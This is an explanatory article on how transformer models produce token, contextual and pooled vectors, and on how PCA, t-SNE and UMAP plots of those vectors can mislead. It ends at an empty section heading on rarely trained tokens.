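# Visualising token-level, contextual and pooled representations in transformer models

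## How a transformer turns text into token, contextual and pooled vectors

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and computes with those lists. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. Some vectors stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, some for one word at one place in one text, and some for a whole text. Researchers reduce each kind to two dimensions and plot the results to see which items lie close together. What we can learn from a dot depends on which stage of the computation its vector comes from, even though the plots look much alike.

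### From text to starting vectors

The first step, tokenisation, uses a fixed vocabulary to split the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting this sentence into characters gives 36 tokens, and sequences become very long. Splitting it into words gives seven tokens (eight with the full stop), but a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still fails on new words. Current models therefore use subwords. Common words stay whole, rarer ones are split into segments such as "pre" or "cious", and single characters remain in the vocabulary so that the model can represent any word. A dot in a token plot may therefore represent only part of a word. Our example contains only common words, so we assume that it becomes eight tokens.

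Each vocabulary item has a number that picks out one row in a table of V rows and d columns, where V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the length of every vector. That row is the token's input embedding. BERT, a Google model described by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), has 30,000 vocabulary items and, in its smaller version, d = 768, so its table holds about 23 million numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they do not change afterwards, so "apple" gets the same row in the pie sentence and in "the apple of her eye".

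A model can do little with the table of token vectors alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no layers, which looks up a token's vector and converts it directly into a prediction of the next token. At best, such a model can approximate how often one token follows another.

Lookup also loses the order of the words. Vaswani and colleagues restored it by adding to each embedding a fixed vector for its position, computed with sine and cosine functions. BERT and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) instead add a learned vector for each position, which Vaswani and colleagues had also tried, with nearly identical results. In all these models, "apple" as the sixth token and "apple" as the sixtieth share a row in the embedding table but enter the first layer as different vectors.

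Many newer models add nothing at this stage. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotary position embedding, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls the predominant method and attributes to the LLaMA and DeepSeek model families, among others. It works inside attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Before the comparison, the model takes the coordinates of each vector in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a pair that turns by θ per token. The vector at position m turns by mθ and the vector at position n by nθ. Turning both by the same amount would leave their inner product unchanged, so only the difference, (m − n)θ, affects the result. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the angle for pair ℓ as

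θₗ = b^(−2ℓ/d), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

where b is a constant called the base and d is here the length of the vectors under comparison. With b = 10,000 the first pair turns by a full radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of one, slowly enough to tell apart offsets of thousands of tokens. Su and colleagues list among the method's merits that the dependency between tokens decays as their distance grows. That is a tilt towards nearby text, and it is worth remembering when a plot seems to show little influence from far away.

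### Attention and the feed-forward layer

So far no token has affected any other. Attention changes that. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the result. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

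Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values (this V is not the vocabulary size), and dₖ is the dimension of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

If the scaled scores at "pie" are 2 for "apple", 1 for "best" and 0 for "the", and the rest are low enough to ignore, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the three value vectors multiplied by these weights. A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

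Distance between tokens affects attention only through the position scheme. A token 2,000 places back is one step away, as is the adjacent token, whereas in older recurrent networks a signal had to pass through every position in between. Vaswani and colleagues considered restricting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens to save computation, and noted that the longest path would then grow to the order of n/r for a text of n tokens. If each layer reaches back 500 tokens, information from 2,000 tokens away needs four layers to arrive. They also acknowledge that full attention blurs information by averaging over many positions. Attention spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, for example, would give each one a weight of 0.0005. They use multiple heads partly to counteract this blurring.

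After attention comes the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It processes each position separately, so it can transform information that attention has brought in from other positions, such as those in a distant sentence, but can't bring in any itself.

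### The residual stream

Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the vector already at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

The vector hₗ is the hidden state at that position after layer ℓ. The final state equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all L layers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream.

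The token's starting vector is therefore still a term in the sum at the last layer, which is one reason to expect hidden states to group by token as well as by meaning. Later layers may partly cancel it, though, as Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete earlier information by writing its negative into the stream. They also dislike the word "embedding" for these vectors, because part of the stream at one position is often used for information about other tokens. The position of a point labelled "pie" in a plot may therefore depend on another token in the text, such as "grandma".

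The stream is not a plain sum in every transformer, because normalisation steps rescale vectors to a standard size. GPT-2 normalises only the input to each component and leaves the stream alone, but BERT normalises the stream after every addition, which rescales the earlier terms. Vectors can also be recorded at several points in a layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) records six per layer at each position: the output of each normalisation, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward layer before they are added to the stream, and the stream after each of the two additions. "Hidden state" normally means the stream after the second addition, but a plot that does not specify this could be showing a different vector.

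### What a hidden state can contain

Designers decide which positions may enter the attention average. In a causal model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, each position draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Since every layer applies the same mask, later tokens can't affect a position indirectly either. The state at "apple" depends only on "My grandma makes the best apple", and would be the same if the sentence went on to discuss apple trees.

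BERT is bidirectional. It has no such mask, so every position draws on the whole text. Devlin and colleagues argued that the left-only restriction could be very harmful for tasks such as question answering, where context on both sides matters. They trained BERT to recover hidden tokens from the surrounding text, which a model can only do well if it uses both sides.

In a causal model, the first token's state contains no context at any layer, while the last token's state can draw on the whole text. A scatter plot of all the hidden states from one long text therefore mixes vectors with almost no context and vectors with thousands of tokens of it, and readers can't tell them apart unless the colours show position.

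### Measuring closeness

Two measures of closeness recur throughout work on these vectors. Cosine similarity compares directions, and Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

dist(u, v) = √ Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours. Take the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The first two have a cosine similarity of 1, and the third has a similarity of 0 with both. But the first vector's Euclidean distance is 9 from the second and only about 1.4 from the third. If all vectors have length one, the two measures rank neighbours identically, because the squared Euclidean distance between u and v is then 2 − 2cos(u, v).

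Ning and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the vector at the first position of a text is typically far longer than the rest. A few such vectors can dominate a plot that relies on Euclidean distance and hide any structure in the others, whereas cosine distance ignores length.

### Three objects to plot

We can therefore draw three things. The version of LLaMA that Ning and colleagues used has 32 layers and d = 4,096. As an example, we assume a text of 2,000 tokens and, as a round figure, a vocabulary of 32,000.

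| Object | Shape | Numbers in this example | One dot stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding table | V × d | about 131 million | a vocabulary item, in no text |
| Hidden states | (L + 1) × T × d | about 270 million | one token of the text, after one layer |
| Pooled vector | d | 4,096 | the whole text, or one chunk of it |

A model with L = 32 layers has L + 1 = 33 layers of hidden states, because the starting vectors count as layer 0. For a text of T = 2,000 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each vector, the hidden states contain 33 × 2,000 × 4,096 = 270,336,000 numbers. The embedding table's size and contents don't depend on the text.

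A model's contextual vectors contain too many numbers to plot in full. Ning and colleagues ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA and took six vectors per token at each layer, which produced roughly 100 billion numbers. Before plotting, they cut each vector from 4,096 coordinates to 512 with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method of reducing dimensions. For many of the plots, they then averaged over passages or positions. Every hidden-state plot involves similar choices about how to reduce the data.

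A pooled vector replaces the 66,000 vectors of our example with one. The simplest method is to average the hidden states of one layer. Devlin and colleagues instead put a special classification token at the front of every text and use its final state to represent the text, though they warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence summary until the model is trained further on a task. Their method also depends on bidirectional attention. In a causal model, a token at the front cannot attend to the text after it, so the final state at the last position is used instead. For a long document, each section can be pooled separately to give a handful of chunk vectors.

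If someone rewrote one sentence in a long document, thousands of tokens from the passage of interest, which of these pictures would change?

Editing a text does not change the embedding table or, in a causal model, any hidden state before the edit. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard causal transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts give different final states at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. Each position after the edit is the last token of the text up to that point, so the theorem applies there too. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

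However, two "different" states can be very close together. Those comparisons counted two states as the same only if they lay within 0.000001 of each other. The actual distances were well above that, but the theorem sets no lower limit on them, so two states can differ in every coordinate and still be plotted on the same pixel. Pooling can shrink the difference further, because it averages over thousands of positions, many of which the edit may have barely changed. How far an edit moves the dots therefore has to be measured.

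## Projecting high-dimensional vectors onto a page

A hidden state can have several thousand dimensions, so plotting it on a two-dimensional page discards most of the information in it. What is lost depends on the method. PCA projects the points onto a fixed plane, while t-SNE and UMAP rearrange them to keep neighbours together.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the flat view in which the points are most spread out. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the procedure. Put the vectors into a table X with n rows, one per vector, and d columns. Subtract each column's mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. Then compute the covariance matrix

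S = XᵀX / (n − 1)

Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions a (of length one) that satisfy

S a = λ a

The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along a. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the horizontal axis, and the one with the next largest, which is perpendicular to it, gives the vertical axis. A vector's position on the page is its inner product with each of the two. The share of variance that the plot keeps is

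(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot is a very good approximation of the data. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and their first two components may account for far less of the variance.

PCA can shorten the distance between two points but can't lengthen it. Dots that are far apart therefore represent vectors at least that far apart, but dots that are close together may represent vectors that differ greatly in a direction the plot doesn't show. Suppose an edit moves a LLaMA hidden state, which has 4,096 coordinates, in a random direction. On average, the plot captures 2/4,096 of the squared distance, so the dot moves only about 2% of the true distance. PCA also ranks directions by variance, regardless of whether they are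 relevant to the reader's question. If a distant sentence shifts a hidden state along the fortieth component, a two-component plot doesn't show the shift, however consistent it is.

### Equidistant points

Data with no preferred direction at all are the worst case for PCA, and we can work this case out exactly. Take 101 points in 101 dimensions, where point i has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Every pair is √2 apart. The covariance matrix is

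S = (I − J/101) / 100

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. There is no variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), because each point's coordinates sum to one. In each of the other 100 perpendicular directions the variance is exactly 1/100. The total is 1, so the first two components keep 2/(101 − 1) = 2% of it.

Jolliffe and Cadima note that equal singular values leave the order of the components undefined. Here all 100 are equal, so software may return any two perpendicular directions in the space the components span as the first two components. One valid horizontal axis has entries of +0.1 for fifty of the points, −0.1 for another fifty and 0 for the last. The vertical axis can split each fifty in half in the same way. The plot then consists of four dots, each with 25 points stacked on it, and a single point in the middle. It shows four perfect clusters that don't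 exist in the data, and the only warning is that the two components explain just 2% of the variance.

No other flat plot can show the equal distances either, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other. With 101 points, the largest distance in any flat plot is at least nine times the smallest. If the smallest distance is 1 and the largest is D, discs of diameter 1 centred on the points do not overlap, and they all fit into a region at most D + 1 across. That region has an area of at most π(D + 1)²/4 and each disc has an area of π/4, so (D + 1)² is at least 101 and D is at least 9.

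In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) describe what they call the crowding problem. Many points can lie at a moderate distance from a given point in a high-dimensional space, and a flat map has too little room for them. They give the example of 11 mutually equidistant points in ten dimensions.

### t-SNE

Their method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up most distances in order to keep neighbours together. It first converts distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour is

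p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. Suppose there are three other points, at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and 2σᵢ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

The width σᵢ controls how many points count as neighbours. Users set it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, defined as 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. In the example, H is 1.03 and the perplexity is about 2, so point i has roughly two effective neighbours. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity. This width is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, which removes most differences in density before the algorithm places any points on the page.

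The next step is to average the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. On the page, the similarity of dots yᵢ and yⱼ is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. The algorithm then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The two kinds of error affect the sum very differently. A pair of neighbours that the plot places too far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.023. A pair that the plot wrongly places close together, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, adds −0.002. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q's must sum to one and a larger q for that pair leaves less for the others.

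The formula for q also stretches gaps. An earlier version of the method used exp(−distance²) on the page, which is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.00012 at distance 3. The newer curve reaches those values at distances 1.3 and 90 (ignoring the normalising sums). This relieves the crowding because moderately distant points can move far apart, but it also makes the white space between two clusters partly a product of the method.

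Van der Maaten and Hinton place the points at random and run 1,000 steps of gradient descent. For the first 50 steps they multiply every p by 4. This "early exaggeration" pulls the clusters tight and leaves room for them to move past one another. The descent ends at a local minimum, so a different random start can produce a different plot.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, begin with a graph that connects each point to its k nearest neighbours. The edge from i to j has the weight

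w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is set so that the k weights sum to log₂ k. With k = 16, the weights sum to 4 for every point, in dense and sparse regions alike. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If the weight is a in one direction and b in the other, the combined edge has weight a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9.

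UMAP then arranges the dots like a system of springs. Each edge pulls its two dots together with a force proportional to its weight, while a random sample of other dots pushes them away. The forces weaken gradually until the layout settles. UMAP usually computes the starting arrangement from the graph, which makes the layout more stable than a random start would.

Small values of k show fine detail, and large ones show the overall shape. Another setting, min-dist, controls how tightly dots can pack. McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic, so readers can infer little about the data from the density of a UMAP cluster.

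| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | never longer than in the data; large ones survive best | unreliable beyond close neighbours | unreliable beyond close neighbours |
| Neighbourhoods | close points stay close, but distant ones may land among them | largely kept | largely kept |
| Cluster size | kept in the two directions shown | unreliable | unreliable |
| Axes | directions of greatest variance | no meaning | no meaning |

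McInnes and colleagues argue, from comparing plots by eye, that UMAP captures more of the overall arrangement than t-SNE. In their UMAP plot of handwritten digits, for instance, the zeros and ones lie at opposite corners and similar digits form neighbouring clumps. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) warn in *Cluster and then Embed* that both methods distort the positions and sizes of clusters and the distances between them. They generated ten equidistant clusters in ten dimensions. PCA plotted the clusters on top of one another. t-SNE separated them but put some in the middle and the rest in a surrounding ring, although no cluster in the data is more central than any other.

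### Clear clusters from nearly uniform distances

Several proofs support the use of t-SNE to find clusters. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that an optimal plot from SNE, the forerunner of t-SNE, keeps well-separated clusters apart. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that t-SNE recovers such clusters during early exaggeration. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that t-SNE separates the clusters in a broad class of data, including well-separated groups drawn from bell-shaped and similar distributions. It also gives theoretical evidence that t-SNE recovers part of the structure in data outside this class.

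Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* that real datasets often violate this condition, and gave examples in which t-SNE hides clusters despite a strong signal in the data. Tuning the settings did not help, because a plot with a lower divergence can show the clusters less clearly.

Even where the guarantees hold, they run from the data to the plot: if there are separate clusters, the plot will contain them. A reader has the plot and wants to know about the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *T-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied this reverse inference and found that it fails. They open with three inputs:

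- In one dataset, all pairwise distances are nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot has two prominent clusters.
- Another splits easily into two clusters, apart from a single point placed to do damage, and its plot is a shapeless blob.
- In the last, a third of the points are outliers, but the plot has two well-separated clusters and gives no sign of them.

They measure how strong a clustering is with the silhouette score. For one point it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters with hardly any separation. Their first theorem is that for any dataset with a positive score and any fraction ε, however small, there is an "impostor" dataset whose score is only ε times as high, and t-SNE has exactly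 the same possible outputs for both at every perplexity.

The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance between points leaves p(j|i) unchanged. For example, if points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 2 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 103, so the distances become 10 and about 10.15. A point in the other group was twice as far away as one in the same group, and is now only 1.5% further. The silhouette score drops from 0.5 to about 0.015. But the extra 99 multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of its denominator by the same factor, exp(−99/2σᵢ²), which cancels. t-SNE uses nothing about the data except these probabilities, so the change doesn't affect it.

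An impostor for n points may need as many as n − 1 dimensions. For a 2,000-token text, that is at most 1,999, which fits within the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA's hidden states.

Bergam and colleagues also proved a converse result, that almost identical datasets can give completely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances agree to within any chosen percentage, however small. They changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% at most and got strikingly different plots.

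The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so members of a group are still closer to one another than to outsiders, and in that sense its groups are real. Nearly uniform distances may even conceal meaningful groups. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, noise made the distances more alike as the dimension grew, while the t-SNE plot barely changed. They accept that because t-SNE ignores an added constant, it may help filter out such noise. Clear clusters in a t-SNE plot are therefore decent evidence that groups exist, but very poor evidence that they are far apart.

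The absence of clusters in a plot is also weak evidence that the data has none. In an experiment with 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall mean. It became the nearest neighbour of most other points and destroyed the two clusters in the t-SNE plot. They then tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, representing each article as a 1,024-dimensional vector from the transformer RoBERTa. Adding 220 vectors designed to link the groups could halve the plot's silhouette score, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters.

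The outliers do little damage to a t-SNE plot because t-SNE understates their distance from other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest in a t-SNE plot cannot be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. The extremely long vector that Ning and colleagues found at the first position of a text could therefore be hard to notice beside an ordinary cluster in a t-SNE plot, though it would probably dominate the first axis of a PCA plot.

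UMAP had similar weaknesses in their preliminary experiments. Its plots of real and impostor data looked alike, although the clusters changed places, and it tended to put outliers deep inside clusters. However, adding a single point disrupted the plot less than it did with t-SNE.

### Checks on a single plot

A PCA plot should come with the share of variance it keeps. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, cut-off for deciding how many components to retain. A plot that keeps 10% may still be useful, but the reader should know that it omits the other 90%.

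For t-SNE and UMAP, the natural question is how many neighbours survive. Let Nₖ(i) be the k nearest neighbours of point i among the original vectors and Mₖ(i) its k nearest neighbours on the page. The neighbourhood recall is

Rₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)| / k

A score of 0.4 with k = 15 means that, on average, six of a dot's fifteen neighbours are genuine. Random placement would score k/(n − 1), which is 0.0075 for 2,000 tokens. Recall treats every false neighbour alike. Another common score, trustworthiness, penalises a false neighbour more if it comes from far away:

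Tₖ = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers the points j that are among the k nearest to i on the page but not in the data, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the data. A score of 1 means there are no false neighbours. Swapping the roles of page and data gives the continuity score, which penalises lost neighbours instead.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, point out that such scores are hard to interpret for a single plot and may depend on the choice of k. They are more useful for comparing plots. If the points have labels, such as topics, van der Hoorn and colleagues propose checking the neighbour graph before drawing anything. For each point, their precision is the share of its edge weight that goes to points with the same label, and their recall is the share of same-label points that it connects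 to. If the graph does not connect points with the same label, no layout based on it can be expected to group them. If the graph connects them well but the plot does not show the groups, the layout is to blame.

Readers should also ask for reruns with other random seeds, perplexities and values of k. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP plots necessarily differ from run to run. To compare two plots, they shift, rotate and rescale one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining distances between corresponding dots (the Procrustes distance). On a dataset of a million cells, UMAP plots made from 5% of the data matched the full plot better than t-SNE plots did at any sample size. Ning and colleagues ran UMAP repeatedly on transformer states. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running t-SNE several times and picking the best map. Given what Yang and colleagues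 found about the divergence, however, it is safer to show several runs than only the one with the lowest divergence.

A method can produce false structure on every run, so a stable result may still be an artefact. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube and got spurious structure when k, the number of neighbours, was small. They describe detecting such cases as an open research topic.

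A shuffled control can help show whether clusters reflect relationships between coordinates. It shuffles each coordinate separately across the points, which keeps the coordinate's values but removes any relationship with the others, and then repeats the whole procedure with the same settings. Clusters that remain come from the method or from a single coordinate. A single coordinate can produce clusters because some transformers have outlier dimensions, coordinates with values large enough to dominate every distance. Shuffling the labels instead leaves the dots in place and tests whether the colours could have lined up with the clusters by chance.

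An impostor dataset could pass all of these tests, because its neighbours are genuine and its clusters would probably vanish in the shuffled version, as real clusters should. To find out how strong the clusters are, we have to compute the silhouette score or a similar measure on the original vectors.

### Comparing layers and conditions

Many questions about transformers require comparing plots, such as plots of the same tokens at layers 5 and 20, or of the same passage with and without an earlier sentence. If someone fits a separate projection to each set of vectors, we can't meaningfully compare a dot's position in one plot with its position in another.

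With PCA, the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a token at (3, 1) in one plot and (−3, 1) in the next may not have moved. If two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can swap or rotate the axes. The leading directions may also differ between layers, so that the horizontal axis represents one property at layer 5 and another at layer 20. In t-SNE and UMAP, the loss depends only on distances between plotted points, so a rotated or reflected plot fits equally well. Separate runs may also put the clusters in different places.

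Procrustes alignment removes shifts, rotations and differences in scale between two plots, but it can't correct for projections onto different directions. Its rescaling also hides any real growth in the vectors.

The better approach is to fit one PCA to the vectors from all conditions together, and then use the same mean μ and the same two directions for every vector:

y = (a₁ · (x − μ), a₂ · (x − μ))

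All the plots should also have the same axis limits. A dot then moves only if its vector has moved, and we can compare the movement on the page with the distance between the two vectors in the original space. This works across layers because they all add to one residual stream and so share coordinates. It would not work across two separately trained models, whose coordinates don't correspond. Basic t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, so all conditions have to go into one run, where each condition's points affect the positions of the others.

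A shared PCA can still favour some conditions over others. If the vectors at layer 20 are ten times as long as those at layer 5, they contribute about a hundred times as much variance and largely determine the axes. The layer 5 tokens may then shrink to a speck that looks like a tight cluster. Rescaling each layer to the same overall variance before fitting prevents this, but hides how much the vectors grew. Either way, the share of variance kept should be reported for each layer, because the overall share can be high even when the plot captures little of one layer's variance.

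## Input token embeddings: plotting the vocabulary

A vocabulary plot has one dot for each row of a model's embedding table, so it is the same for every prompt. It can also be complete, whereas plots of hidden states have to rely on samples. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* points out that we can examine all of BERT's roughly 30,000 rows, but we can never see a token in all its possible contexts.

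GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, about 39 million in total, and anyone can read them from the model file without running the model. *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that GPT-2 uses the same table at its output, where it scores each possible next token by comparing the final hidden state with that token's row. Embeddings shared in this way are called "tied". A row in a tied model reflects both how the token works as input and when it is a likely prediction, while a row in an untied model's input table reflects only how the token works as input.

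### Neighbour lists and maps

The simplest way to study a row is to compute its cosine similarity with every other row and sort the results. Suppose each row had only two numbers: (3, 1) for "apple", (2, 1) for "pear" and (−1, 2) for "the". The similarity of "apple" is 0.99 with "pear" and −0.14 with "the", so "pear" comes first. A neighbour list uses every coordinate, so it has no projection error. But every token has ten nearest neighbours, however poor the matches, so the list should include the similarity scores.

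To make a map, we apply PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to all the rows and colour the dots by some property. *Visualizing BERT* does this with t-SNE for a large version of BERT. Verbs with similar meanings form clusters. Word fragments, which BERT marks with "##", lie mostly in the lower part of the map, away from the whole words, though some are mixed in with them. In that lower part, common English suffixes form one cluster and the endings of names form another. We can check whether fragments are separated from whole words without a map by finding what share of each fragment's ten nearest rows are also fragments, then comparing the average with the share of fragments in the vocabulary.

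*Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* examines a smaller BERT model, whose PCA plot has a tuft at the top. Colouring the dots showed that the tuft consists of numbers. The vocabulary contains every one-digit and two-digit number, 258 three-digit numbers and 304 four-digit ones, mostly years from the past five centuries. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, the years lie along a curve, with tokens such as "80s" near the matching years. Round numbers such as 1000 and 5000 are closer to the three-digit numbers, and "million" and "billion" are near adjectives. The tokeniser has no information about the order of the years, so this order must come from training, presumably because nearby years occur in similar texts. The years also form a rough line under PCA, so the curve is less likely to be an artefact of t-SNE and UMAP.

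Other groups have little to do with meaning. GPT-2 has separate vocabulary items for "apple" with and without a space before it. The rows of such pairs are usually similar, but across the whole vocabulary, tokens with a leading space and tokens without one form two distinct groups. Common tokens in GPT-2 also have rows with smaller norms on average. The UMAP plot of the smaller BERT has a large loop with rare fragments on one side and common words on the other, though the plot's creator wondered whether the loop was an artefact.

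### Does the vocabulary form a smooth surface?

UMAP assumes that the data lie on a manifold, a smooth shape that looks flat from close up, like the surface of a ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on four embedding tables. For each token, they counted how many tokens lie within a distance r and measured how the count N grows with r. On an evenly covered sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by four, and in a solid block it multiplies the count by eight. For a shape of dimension D,

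log N(r) = D log r + constant

so a graph of log N against log r is a straight line with slope D. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

The null hypothesis, that the token's neighbourhood is smooth and not too sharply curved, has two versions. In the stricter version, the neighbourhood is a manifold and the slope should stay constant, so a significant change leads to rejection. The looser version allows a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at small and large scales, such as a long, narrow strip. A small disc on the strip grows in two directions, but once the disc is wider than the strip, it gains area only along the strip's length, and the slope falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall as r grows but can't rise, so only a significant rise leads to rejection. Robinson and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001 for each token, and they stress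 that a failure to reject is inconclusive.

They tested GPT-2 and three other open models: Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llemma 7B, which specialises in mathematics.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | 0.1% of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

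About one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. With uncorrected p-values, chance alone would produce nearly as many failures. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, in which case the counts are far above chance. Even if the correction had been left out, multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its number of tokens, a strict correction, would still give results between about 0.0001 and 0.008. So it is fairly safe to conclude that each table has at least one irregular point, but much less safe to trust the full list of irregular tokens.

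Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins", may cause irregularities. But Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, and no readable token appears on both their lists. If ambiguity were the main cause, we would expect some overlap. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to training.

They also argue that the tables can't be manifolds as a whole because the estimated dimension varies so much from token to token. At small radii in GPT-2, the median estimate is 389, with a quarter below about 20 and a quarter above about 531. These estimates are probably rough. At a slope of 389, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by only 2.8%, so small errors in distance can change the estimate a lot.

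UMAP assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface but produces a layout whether or not they do, so the loop in the BERT plot is not evidence that BERT's vocabulary forms a loop. PCA and neighbour lists don't assume a surface, so they are a useful check. Robinson and colleagues saw what look like a sharp point at "ember" and a narrow neck at ":" in a PCA view of part of Mistral's vocabulary, and a smooth surface can fit such features only by curving steeply. They also predict, from a theorem about generic transformers, that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave the experiments to future work.

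### Rarely trained tokens

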